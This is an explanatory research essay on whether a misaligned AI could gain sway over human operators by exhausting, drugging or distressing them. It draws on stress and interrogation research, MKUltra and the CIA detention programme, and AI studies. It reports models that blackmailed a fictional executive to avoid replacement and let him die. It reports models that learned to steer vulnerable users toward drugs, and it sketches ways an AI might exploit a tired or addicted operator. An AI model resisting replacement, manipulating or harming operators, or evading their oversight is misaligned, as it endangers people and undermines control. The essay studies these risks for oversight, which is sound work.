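Stress researchers usually don't rely only on what people say they feel. Their standard method is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants give a speech in a mock job interview and then do mental arithmetic aloud. *Inducing stress, experiencing stress* (Wesarg-Menzel and Engert, 2026) dates the test to 1993 and calls it one of the most widely used ways of causing stress in a laboratory. In the procedure described in *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect*, two people in white coats watch without responding to friendliness, the arithmetic comes as a surprise, and participants believe that experts will study a video of their performance. The test reliably raises cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress.

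Cingl (2018), in *Social learning under acute stress*, used a group version of this test to find out whether stressed people rely more on others. A computer chose one of two bags of blue and yellow marbles, and 140 participants, mostly students, estimated how likely it was to have chosen each bag, earning more for better estimates. They first saw the colours of a few marbles drawn from the chosen bag, then learned which bag some other participants thought more likely. Between two blocks of this task, half the participants went through the stress test while the others read a text aloud and counted.

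The test raised cortisol sharply in the stressed group, who also rated themselves as more nervous. But it didn't change how much they relied on other people's choices compared with the marbles they had seen themselves. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, and the data are consistent with a change of only about two percentage points either way, whereas a typical response to new information was more than 20 points.

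Cingl had expected stress to make people rely more on others, partly because an earlier experiment found that men in the US Navy became more willing to accept a partner's opinion when threatened with tear gas. But Cingl notes that the researchers gave no evidence that the men were stressed, and that they measured conformity crudely.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict between this result and the anxiety experiments. People guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph have little to go on except their confidence in their own judgment, so an emotion that lowers confidence can have a large effect. In the marble task, participants could work out roughly how much each piece of evidence was worth. Operators do both kinds of task: checking whether a log shows an unauthorised file transfer is more like the marble task, while judging whether an agent's plan "seems safe"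 is more like guessing a weight.

There is stronger evidence that stress makes people worse at checking. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined many experiments and found that acute stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking. A reviewer needs working memory to keep an agent's stated plan in mind while reading what it did, and cognitive flexibility to drop the assumption that the code is fine when something doesn't fit.

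It is less clear whether stress makes people take more risks. A 2016 meta-analysis by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand found that stress made decisions slightly riskier and slightly worse overall. In *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014) found that stress affected risk-taking in lotteries with known odds but not people's dislike of unknown odds. Decisions about AI systems more typically involve unknown odds. Cingl describes the literature as far from a consensus. Even if stress clearly made people take more risks, that wouldn't reliably help a misaligned AI, because an operator under deadline pressure may see refusing a request as the risky choice.

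### Pressure and self-control

One theory of why people give in under questioning is that resisting takes self-control, which runs down. The idea is closely related to the theory of ego depletion, which has held up poorly. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues, 2025) tested the self-control theory in two experiments, with 154 and 486 students.

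An interviewer asked each student about 20 past offences or unethical acts, such as plagiarism. In the interrogation group, every denial immediately led to 32 tedious follow-up questions, while frequent admissions supposedly meant meeting a police officer later. A second group faced the same number of tedious questions but couldn't avoid them by admitting anything, and a control group faced neither the tedious questions nor the meeting. The students then worked on word puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The researchers treated giving up early as a sign of reduced self-control.

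Across both experiments, the interrogation group gave up after 8.5 minutes on average, the group asked only tedious questions after 10.0 and the control group after 10.9. The order fits the theory, but the effects were modest. In each experiment alone, the gap between the interrogation and control groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Tedious questions alone had no significant effect in either experiment.

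The second experiment also came close to testing whether people who are already worn down are easier to exploit. Some students did the impossible puzzles before the interview, which should have used up their self-control and led to more admissions, but they didn't admit more. Heemskerk and colleagues suspect that the puzzles weren't tiring enough, which is plausible, since half an hour of puzzles is much less tiring than a month of bad sleep. But the theory still lacks its most important evidence, that people who arrive depleted give in more.

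An operator faces similar pressure, because approving a request is usually quicker than refusing it and any harm comes later. Heemskerk and colleagues tested the theory that people under such pressure choose quick relief. General experiments on stress and patience give this theory little support. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis, found that stress did not significantly increase people's tendency to choose a smaller sum of money now over a larger one later. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and an end to unpleasant questioning may tempt people more than money does.

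### Deferring, resisting or withdrawing

Even a single emotion can have different effects on behaviour. In negotiation experiments by Brooks and Schweitzer, which did not involve Gino, anxious people made lower first offers and bigger concessions, but they also walked away earlier. An AI trying to get something from an anxious operator would benefit from her concessions, but it might not benefit if she walked away, because leaving a request unanswered usually blocks it, and a rested colleague may take over if she goes on sick leave.

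Negotiators who were confident in their skill largely avoided these effects. Operators are probably more confident about reviewing code than students are about guessing weights, so anxiety may affect them less. Treating anxiety as excitement can also help. Brooks found that people did better at public speaking, karaoke singing and maths when they first said "I am excited" aloud than when they tried to calm down.

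Pressure can also provoke resistance. Heemskerk and colleagues cite research in which suspects became less cooperative under confrontational questioning. They found a smaller effect on self-control in their second experiment, where they asked about more serious offences, and suggest that the higher stakes may have prompted people to resist. The stakes are also high for an operator who knows that a request matters.

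Anger is a particular problem for any system that deliberately causes distress. In the 2008 experiments, anger made people less receptive to an adviser who had not caused it, and Gino and Schweitzer expect a stronger effect when the adviser is the cause. An operator who discovered that an AI had been making her life harder would have good reason to be angry with it and to look more closely at everything else it had done.

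The experiments also cover very short periods. According to Cingl, the cortisol response to the Trier test lasts 40 to 60 minutes after the stress ends, and the effect of film clips presumably wears off sooner. An AI that used stress this way would have to present its request to the operator while the effect lasted, or keep her under stress for weeks. None of these experiments shows how weeks of stress affect a person's willingness to agree.

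### Alcohol and other drugs

Police often question people who have been drinking, so psychologists have studied whether alcohol makes people suggestible, with mixed results. In a 2015 field study by Kim van Oorsouw and colleagues, intoxicated people remembered less of a mock crime and went along with more suggestions about it. Amelia Mindthoff and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that low levels of intoxication affected scores on a standard suggestibility test. In a 1999 experiment by Pekka Santtila and colleagues, people who had been drinking were less suggestible than sober people.

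The amount people drank and how well they remembered events probably explain some of this. Someone who was drunk during an event remembers it poorly, so they have less to check a false suggestion against. That would matter more for an operator recalling an incident than for one deciding on a new request. None of these three experiments measured whether people would sign a false confession or approve something they should refuse.

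In Claude Steele and Robert Josephs' theory of "alcohol myopia", alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most obvious at the moment. This could explain why drinking might make people either easier or harder to influence. A drinker who sees an urgent request might grant it without thinking about the consequences, but one who sees a prominent warning might focus on little else. If the theory is right, the design of an approval screen could affect the decision more than the drinking does.

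Alcohol's effect on checking is much clearer, since it impairs attention, coordination and memory. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety and insomnia, also slow people down and make it harder to form new memories. An operator taking them might approve a plan and later not remember what she approved. But if anxious people defer because they doubt themselves, calming an operator with these drugs could make her less deferential, even though she would be a worse reviewer.

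Lilian Kloft and colleagues reported in 2020 that cannabis made people more prone to false memories, an effect that seems to resemble suggestibility. This could help someone who wanted an operator to misremember an incident, but it isn't evidence that the operator would follow instructions.

Stimulants can restore some of the alertness that a tired person has lost, which in the short term is the opposite of what an AI seeking careless review would want. They can also keep people awake when they should be sleeping, and some may distort people's sense of how well they are doing. In a 1997 experiment by Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau, sleep-deprived people who took modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, became overconfident in their answers. An overconfident operator might skip a second check, but she would presumably also give less weight to an AI's advice. (Caffeine has been studied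 as an aid to persuasion as well, and intelligence agencies once ran drug programmes of their own, but both are separate subjects.)

Alcohol and other drugs seem more likely than stress to create a dependence that someone could exploit, and exploiting it doesn't require the person to become more suggestible. Blackmail over hidden drinking, for example, could work on an operator who is sober.

Addiction might also change how a person makes decisions. *Risky Decision-Making in Adults with Alcohol Use Disorder*, a meta-analysis, compares people with and without a drinking disorder, mostly on gambling tasks. These comparisons can't show that drinking caused any difference, because people who take more risks may be more likely to start drinking heavily. A misaligned AI also couldn't rely on an operator's addiction, because she might seek treatment or confide in a colleague, or her employer might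 notice and remove the access that made her useful.

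## Has wearing people down worked when humans tried it?

Wearing people down has often made them comply and say false things. It has rarely changed what they believed for long, and people still dispute whether it has produced useful information. Researchers can't ethically starve volunteers or frighten them for months, so the evidence on severe conditions comes from witch trials, prison camps, police stations and secret prisons. These cases are harder to interpret than experiments because captors nearly always combined sleep loss with isolation, threats or pain.

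Whether the pressure worked also depends on what the person applying it wanted. An interrogator usually wants the truth, so a false confession is a failure. A misaligned AI might want only an operator's approval, which takes effect whether or not the operator thinks it is right.

### Confessions to things that never happened

The English witch-finder Matthew Hopkins helped obtain confessions that were certainly false. In the mid-1640s, magistrates in Essex ordered watchers to keep Elizabeth Clarke, an accused witch, from sleeping for two or three nights. Hopkins wrote in *The Discovery of Witches*, his 1647 defence of his work, that on the fourth night she called in several demonic animals, including a spaniel without legs. She then named other women as witches, more accusations followed, and 29 people in the area were condemned at once.

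Hopkins printed his critics' objections along with his answers. One objection was that keeping people awake would "make them say any thing". He answered that the purpose was only to make the animals appear, that judges had since stopped the practice, and that magistrates had perhaps questioned the accused again after they slept. Questioning them again would have been a sensible check. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* (Leach, 2016) describes the case of John Lowes, a clergyman who confessed to a pact with the Devil after several days and nights without sleep. He retracted the confession once he had slept, but the authorities hanged him anyway.

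An operator who regretted an approval after a good night's sleep could usually withdraw it. But if the agent had already used its access to copy a model's weights to an outside server, withdrawing the approval would not undo the copying.

Modern police interrogations have produced false confessions too. Krizan and Curran cite Richard Leo and Steven Drizin, who analyzed proven false confessions and found that the vast majority followed long interrogations, averaging 16 hours. An interrogation that long runs into the night unless it starts in the morning. Danial Williams, one of four American sailors known as the Norfolk Four, falsely confessed to a murder between 5 and 6 a.m., after 11 hours of interrogation.

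The 16-hour average covers only confessions that later proved false. Estimating how much a long interrogation raises the risk of a false confession would also require knowing how often equally long ones ended in true confessions or none. Fear and repeated accusations may matter more than tiredness, though the false-confession experiment with students suggests that sleep loss contributes.

Some innocent people confess to make the questioning stop, while others come to believe they are guilty. Krizan and Curran think fatigue could contribute to both, though they say nobody has established how much fatigue it takes. An operator who approved a request just to be done with it would at least know that she had not properly checked it, and might review it the next day.

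### Prisoners in the Korean War

During the Korean War, some captured American flyers signed false confessions that they had taken part in germ warfare. Many people at home suspected a mysterious new technique called brainwashing. Farber, Harlow and West (1957) argued in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)* that ordinary psychology was enough to explain the confessions. Hunger, exhaustion and disease had weakened the prisoners, who depended on their captors for basic needs and lived in constant fear.

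By one set of criteria, 15% of US Army prisoners "cooperated unduly" with their captors, and 95% failed the strictest standard, which required active resistance throughout captivity. Yet only 21 American prisoners chose to stay under communism after the war, and Farber and his co-authors doubted that all of them had truly converted. The captors got some compliance from many prisoners and false statements from some, but lasting belief from very few.

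Most of the effects on behaviour also seem to have faded. Farber and colleagues argued that prisoners' usual attitudes had never gone away, and that familiar people and places brought them out again. Many former prisoners were still unusually anxious, insecure and suspicious even after their old loyalties returned.

In this account, exhaustion and fear do not produce obedience by themselves. Prisoners learned to comply because their captors could ease their suffering when they did. The captors regarded prisoners who sank into complete apathy as failures. A misaligned AI would have trouble reproducing this because an operator, even one it had helped exhaust, can get relief by going to bed or taking a week off. It also couldn't openly offer her relief in exchange for an approval without revealing what it was doing.

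However, Farber and colleagues thought that this kind of learning is largely automatic. An operator could learn to approve requests quickly because doing so ends an unpleasant task, without noticing the pattern. The "approval fatigue" that Anthropic describes may already work somewhat like this, without the AI intending it.

The 1957 paper is a theoretical analysis based on reports about prisoners, so it can't show how much each condition contributed. It grew out of an Air Force-sponsored study group on survival training. According to the paper, good health and low anxiety help people resist for a while, though probably not indefinitely under extreme conditions, and accurate information about an enemy's methods reduces fear of the unknown. Telling operators that a system might try to benefit from their exhaustion would be an easy way to apply the same measure.

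### The CIA's search for mind control

The CIA began looking for its own ways to control people partly out of worry about communist methods. Its best-known programme, MKUltra, ran from 1953 to 1964. *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the record of a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, lists 149 subprojects. They included research on LSD, alcohol, hypnosis and sleep, and at least six involved tests on people who did not know they were subjects.

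The CIA had little success before MKUltra began. In a memo described by the National Security Archive (2024), the head of an earlier programme, ARTICHOKE, reported that its leaders lacked confidence in the available interrogation techniques and had found no new ones "offering significant advantages". The main evidence of success is a 1952 memo from the CIA's Security Office, which reports complete success in using drugs and hypnosis on suspected double agents. But it describes only two cases, and the officers involved were judging their own work.

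MKUltra could hardly have shown whether wearing people down works. Senator Edward Kennedy told the 1977 hearing that the CIA had acknowledged that its tests on unwitting people made "little scientific sense". The agents monitoring the tests were not qualified observers and could seldom reach the subjects after the first few hours. Even if a drug confused someone for an evening, the tests couldn't show whether it made that person obedient a week later.

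The CIA's MKUltra programme is not known to have produced a reliable way of controlling anyone, although the agency destroyed most of the records in 1973, so an unreported success is possible. According to Stephen Kinzer, whom the National Security Archive cites, drug experiments and "special interrogation" programmes under MKUltra's chief left hundreds of people psychologically damaged.

In 1953, CIA staff secretly gave LSD to Frank Olson, an Army scientist who worked with the agency, at a work retreat. He died in a fall from a New York hotel window about ten days later. The official ruling was suicide, which his family and others have questioned. Investigators later concluded that the drug had contributed to his death. Soon after he died, a CIA manager locked away the LSD at headquarters and moved to stop further tests. A misaligned AI would face a similar risk, because serious harm to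 an operator could prompt an investigation of everything she had been working with, including the AI.

### Did sleep deprivation produce information after 2001?

The fiercest argument about whether coercion works is over the CIA's interrogation of suspected terrorists after 11 September 2001. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) that interrogators had kept detainees awake for up to 180 hours (seven and a half days), and that at least five detainees hallucinated. Interrogators often combined sleep deprivation with physical abuse, so we can't tell what sleep loss did by itself.

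Seven of the 39 detainees known to have undergone the "enhanced" techniques produced no intelligence in CIA custody. Several detainees invented information, including about the terrorist threats the CIA considered most important. Others gave significant accurate information before the techniques began, or without undergoing them. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information or cooperation. However, the other 32 apparently produced at least some intelligence, and the dispute is largely about why they did.

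Defenders of the CIA's interrogation programme think coercion played a large part in getting detainees to talk. *Perspectives on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) Study* (Miles, 2015), a review for the Congressional Research Service, sets out their case. A group of the committee's minority members had "no doubt" that the programme saved lives. Former vice president Dick Cheney called the intelligence vital to preventing another attack. Former attorney general Michael Mukasey wrote that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 2001 attacks, disclosed much valuable information, and that "arguably, what broke him was sleep deprivation".

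The defenders' best argument is that interrogators didn't have to trust what an exhausted man told them. They could check it against other detainees' statements and existing intelligence, so even an unreliable source could be useful. The CIA's inspector general concluded in 2004 that the programme as a whole had helped to identify and capture terrorists. The CIA (2014) maintained, in a reply written in 2013, that the programme had produced unique intelligence. It also criticised the committee for relying on documents without interviewing participants, though a criminal investigation had prevented those interviews.

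The committee concluded that the CIA had credited the techniques with successes they did not produce. It examined 20 of the most prominent examples. In some, the success was unrelated to anything a detainee said during or after the techniques were used. In the rest, the CIA either already had the information from other sources or had obtained it from the detainee before the techniques began. Miles notes that the inspector general also found no evidence that the plots detainees described were imminent.

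The CIA disputed the committee's account of these examples, but admitted that it had never comprehensively and independently analyzed whether the techniques worked. It took no position on whether other methods would have produced the same intelligence, calling the answer unknowable. Some detainees may well have talked because they were exhausted, but nobody can show that exhausting them was necessary, which considerably weakens the defenders' case.

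Senator John McCain, who was tortured as a prisoner of war, said that victims will say whatever they think their torturers want to hear if they believe it will stop the suffering. This is a strong objection to using torture to learn the truth. It is less reassuring about a misaligned AI, because an AI seeking approval for a request needs only a yes, even an insincere one. But McCain was describing people who cannot leave and whose captors can make things worse, and an operator reviewing code after a bad week is in a very different position.

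### High-control religious groups

High-control religious groups, often called cults, are a closer parallel to an AI than prisons are in that they seldom use physical force and depend more on deception and on what they already have in common with a recruit. If they controlled their members mainly by keeping them tired, that would be more worrying for oversight of AI than any evidence from prisons.

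There is little evidence that cults control their members by wearing them down physically. Descriptions of cults often mention sleep loss, but there seems to be no controlled study that separates its effect from the effects of everything else in members' lives. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* describes three things, none of them sleep loss, that together can make someone a "highly deployable agent" of an organisation: the person accepts a particular view of the world, other members monitor them and report back, and the organisation uses psychological, social and material sanctions.

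The psychiatrist Robert Lifton's work on Chinese universities also showed that "thought reform" did not require physically weakening people. New parents and junior doctors also lose a lot of sleep without adopting a new ideology.

A group's members may be tired partly because the group controls them. A member who stays up most of the night to work or pray may do so because she already accepts the leader's authority. An AI would first have to gain that kind of authority over an operator, and an operator who accepted it might do what the AI asked even if she weren't tired.

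Some members do develop a lasting commitment to these groups, which the captors in Korea mostly failed to produce in their prisoners. The comparison is rough because members, unlike prisoners, often join willingly. But it suggests that lasting belief depends more on relationships and persuasion than on physical exhaustion.

### What captors had over their prisoners

Poor sleep doesn't normally put people in someone else's power. Leach describes disturbed sleep among astronauts and polar crews, some of whom report benefiting from the experience. Others try to make these crews' living conditions bearable, while the people who control prisoners' surroundings are trying to break the prisoners' resistance.

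Isolation adds to that control. According to Leach, the Washington Supreme Court observed as early as 1910 that confessions, both true and false, were easier to get from prisoners in solitary confinement. Besides exhausting detainees, the CIA's later programme aimed to make them feel that they were not in control and to create "a relationship of dependence", according to a Justice Department memo that Miles quotes. Fifty years earlier, Farber and colleagues had identified dependency as a central part of the Korean War prisoners' condition.

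An AI has much less power than this over an employee who goes home at night. It would have more over someone who works alone from home, has few friends and confides mainly in the AI, though even that person can sleep, call someone or close the laptop. The table compares these situations. Many of MKUltra's unwitting subjects were not captives, so they are a partial exception to the table's middle column, and that programme achieved little.

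| Condition | What captors or groups had | What an AI has over an employee who goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Control of surroundings | Captors controlled food, rest and living conditions. Religious groups have less control, but can impose material sanctions. | It can affect messages, workload and advice, but has little control over her home. |
| Isolation | Prisoners often had little contact with anyone except their captors. Members of religious groups may have company, but from people who monitor them. | She can talk to family, friends, colleagues or a doctor. |
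| No exit | Prisoners could not leave. Members of religious groups usually could, often at a high personal cost. | She can log off, take leave or resign, and may be able to shut the system down. |
| Control of time | Captors decided when people slept and how long questioning lasted. | It can influence when work reaches her, but she and her employer set her hours. |
| Control of relief | Captors could ease a prisoner's suffering or prolong it. | She can rest or get help without its permission. |

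## Have AI systems pushed people toward sleeplessness, drugs or distress, and was it ever a strategy?

AI systems have given people dangerous medical advice, encouraged simulated users to take drugs and reinforced the delusions of a woman who had barely slept. In staged tests, they have blackmailed fictional executives. But none of the studies, case reports and lawsuits behind these findings shows an AI harming someone's body to gain influence over them. The closest result is from a contrived 2025 test, where most of the models left a fictional executive to die so that he couldn't replace them.

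An AI system can push someone toward sleeplessness, drugs or distress for four reasons. It may make a mistake or go along with what the user wants. Its training may have rewarded it for winning users' approval or keeping them talking, and harmful replies can do both. Some training makes a model behave badly in general, without serving any goal. Finally, a model may harm someone because doing so helps it get something. Only this last reason would make the harm a strategy, and it is hard to establish because the same bad advice could result from any of the four.

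### Mistakes and compliance

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, a salt that doctors once prescribed as a sedative, at a chatbot's suggestion. Nothing suggests that the chatbot gained by this, and an ordinary error is enough to explain the advice.

At least nine US states have made much broader accusations. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe even though it gave users dangerous medical advice, and that minors have become addicted to it. At least eight more states sued in October. According to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), Iowa alleges that the chatbot encourages paranoia and coaches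 people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. If that is true, it matters for the physiological route, because isolation helped give captors power over their prisoners.

OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It says ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Even with an average that low, a few teenagers could be using it for most of the night. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* adds that the incidents may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

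The states attribute the alleged harm to OpenAI putting profit ahead of safety. Even if true, the allegations would not show that ChatGPT had anything to gain from users being sick or frightened. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked into other companies and lied to people. Those would be cases of misalignment, but the news reports don't connect them to anyone's health.

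### Training on users' approval

Developers can train a chatbot on ratings from its own users, such as a thumbs up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from this. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users who were simulated by other language models and who rated its replies. They then trained the model to produce more of what earned high ratings and less of what earned low ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

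In one setting, users treated the chatbot as a therapist. They described something they felt tempted to do, such as taking drugs, and rated the reply more highly if it supported the temptation. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging substance abuse, theft and violence.

It isn't very surprising that a model learns to encourage drug use when every user rewards it for doing so. Real people in therapy often value hard truths, so the researchers also ran versions in which most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage only those users and treat the rest properly. It identified them from clues in their background, which in the main version implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed those hints but left other differences between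 the two groups.

At a company where 100 people supervise an AI system, 2% would be two people. The model in the experiment learned from thousands of simulated conversations, more than two operators could ever provide. A system that targeted its operators this way would more likely have learned the behavior from many ordinary users and then extended it to them.

Another of the settings comes closer to the physiological route. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The reward resulted from a change in the user's condition, as it would if an AI wore down an operator to get a request approved. However, the only reward was a better rating, and the researchers call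 this setting unrealistic because they had built the pleasant experience into it.

It is doubtful that the trained model had anything like a plan. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at its answers, so this doesn't rule out a strategy, but the training is enough to explain the behaviour without one.

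The experiment also covered very short periods, with most conversations lasting one or two turns. When the researchers trained the model on conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and the model did not become much more harmful. They expect manipulation to get more effective as training over long periods improves. Ruining someone's sleep would take weeks, so a model could learn to do it from ratings only if its training linked those ratings to actions it had taken much earlier.

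This work is now two years old, and the model was small even then. A November 2026 follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues), suggests that the targeting depends on what the model can tell about each user. The researchers trained another small model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong and other users give a verdict.

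When the training conversations didn't state what each user wanted, the model became more likely to side with all users. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation, it sided with posters who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking the model to tell posters if they were wrong gave them no measurable protection. When the training conversations did state what each user wanted, at least 96% of the time the model told users who wanted validation that they were in the right, whether or not they were.

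An agent that works with the same operators for months would probably have many clues about who approves things easily. If its training rewarded approval, it might treat operators differently based on those clues. However, neither study had real users, and neither shows a model making someone tired or ill to improve its ratings later.

### Delusions and lost sleep

A chatbot that readily agrees with people may be especially harmful to someone who is losing touch with reality. Pierre and colleagues, who are psychiatrists, describe a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She began using OpenAI's GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she hoped to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself.

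She then spent another sleepless night with the chatbot. It warned her that it could never replace her brother, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later, she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with him. She recovered on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, she was off that medication, back on a prescribed stimulant and talking to the chatbot at length again. The delusions returned after she slept little during air travel.

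Her sleep loss started with her job in the first episode and with travel in the second, not with the chatbot. But the chatbot occupied her for one more night when she badly needed sleep, and it is unclear how much that contributed.

Lost sleep could be a cause of such episodes, a symptom, or both. Going without sleep can help bring on psychosis, but people who are becoming manic also sleep less, and her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist who wasn't involved in her care. He thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause, but that its replies seemed to reinforce her beliefs when she was short of sleep and emotionally vulnerable. An expert quoted by UCSF (2026) suggested that some of these patients might have become ill anyway, but that using a chatbot made the illness start sooner or become more severe.

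Other cases leave the same doubt. According to Wccftech's *Beware Of AI-Induced Psychosis, Warns Psychiatrist After Seeing 12 Cases* (2025), most of the patients seen by one psychiatrist also had other problems, such as lack of sleep or mood disturbances. Case reports also include only people who fell ill. Estimating the risk of talking to a chatbot all night would require counting the people who do it and are fine as well.

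Nothing suggests that the chatbot used the woman's exhaustion to get anything from her, so this isn't a case of the physiological route. It is still relevant to operators, because she had worked with language models and understood them well, and that didn't protect her. But she was also grieving, took a stimulant and described a longstanding tendency toward magical thinking, so most operators would be less vulnerable, even when tired.

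AI can also keep people awake in much more ordinary ways. A developer might stay up until two because her coding agents are making good progress and she wants to assign their next tasks. Her lost sleep would be a side effect of a useful tool. If training had rewarded the agents for keeping her at work, the cause would be like the one Williams and colleagues studied. It would be a strategy only if the agents kept her up because her tiredness served their goals. She might not be able to tell these three cases apart, since she would be equally tired in each.

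### Models that behave badly in general

Some models recommend harmful things to people even when they gain nothing by it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model learned to write flawed code, as they expected, and did so more than 80% of the time. But it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

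Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* reports that when the researchers asked what to do about boredom, the model's suggestions included taking expired medication. It also suggested that someone tired of her husband poison him.

The rate of such answers depends on the questions and the model:

| Model and extra training | Questions | Malicious or otherwise misaligned answers |
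|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | Selected | 0% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code | Selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code | Larger set | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code | Selected | About 50% |
| Various models, bad medical, financial or sports advice | Selected | Up to 40% |

The model didn't become malicious when the users in its training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as the flawed code. OpenAI researchers have proposed a related explanation, that a model picks up many personas from its original training data and narrow training of this kind can strengthen an immoral one.

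These models were open about their misalignment. The one trained on flawed code wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it rated its own alignment 40 out of 100 when researchers asked. It answered most questions normally and gave a malicious answer only now and then. A system that planned to wear an operator down over several weeks would have to act consistently and hide its aims. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed", and it is hard to see what the model would gain if a bored user took old pills.

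The researchers also trained models to behave badly only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the user's message. Such a model would look harmless in tests that didn't include the trigger. The models trained on flawed code were also more likely to deceive. This kind of training might therefore produce a system that is malicious and hard to catch, but the system would also need a goal before it had any reason to exhaust someone.

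### Harm as a means to an end

The best evidence that models will deliberately harm people to get something comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. Each of 16 models from several companies acted as an email agent at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the model later that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had instructions to promote American interests, a goal the company was about to give less weight. Most models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the replacement.

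Anthropic also built a more extreme scenario, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room in conditions that will kill him and the model can cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. The table shows the results for the ten models in that test, with 100 runs per model in each scenario.

| Model | Blackmailed Kyle (conflicting goal and threat of replacement) | Blackmailed Kyle (threat of replacement only) | Left Kyle to die |
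|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

These rates come from scenarios that Anthropic revised until two of its own models misbehaved, so they don't estimate what the models would do in ordinary use. Anthropic also removed honest alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. When it removed both the threat and the conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone. But the blackmail was deliberate. In their written reasoning, the models often acknowledged that it was unethical and then chose it because it would work.

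The blackmail depended on information, and Kyle's distress was a by-product. He would no doubt have been frightened, but the threat would have worked just as well on a calm man who wanted to save his marriage.

In one run, though, distress was part of the plan. Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about his affair in a message disguised as an automated alert, rather than threatening him, so that he would have to deal with a personal crisis instead of the shutdown. This resembles the physiological route because the plan relied on Kyle being in no state to do his job. However, the aim was to keep him busy for an afternoon, and the plan didn't depend on worsening his sleep, health or judgment. Anthropic also picked this run out as an example.

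In the server room test, by contrast, most of the models let Kyle come to physical harm to achieve their goals. They exploited an existing danger and did not have to create one. His death stopped him from replacing them, but it gave them no influence over him, since he could no longer approve anything. An AI that needed an operator's signature would need her alive and at work, so the test is better evidence of how far models would go than of whether they would choose to wear someone down.

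The blackmail scenario also takes place within a day, which leaves no time to damage anyone's sleep. The fact that no model tried this is therefore very weak evidence about what a model would do if it worked with the same person for a year.

### Tests on newer models

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test of whether it blackmails Kyle. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication with 48 runs, covering blackmail and leaking company secrets. The models refused, although a length limit cut off some of the refusals. But the scenarios are now well known, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public ones.

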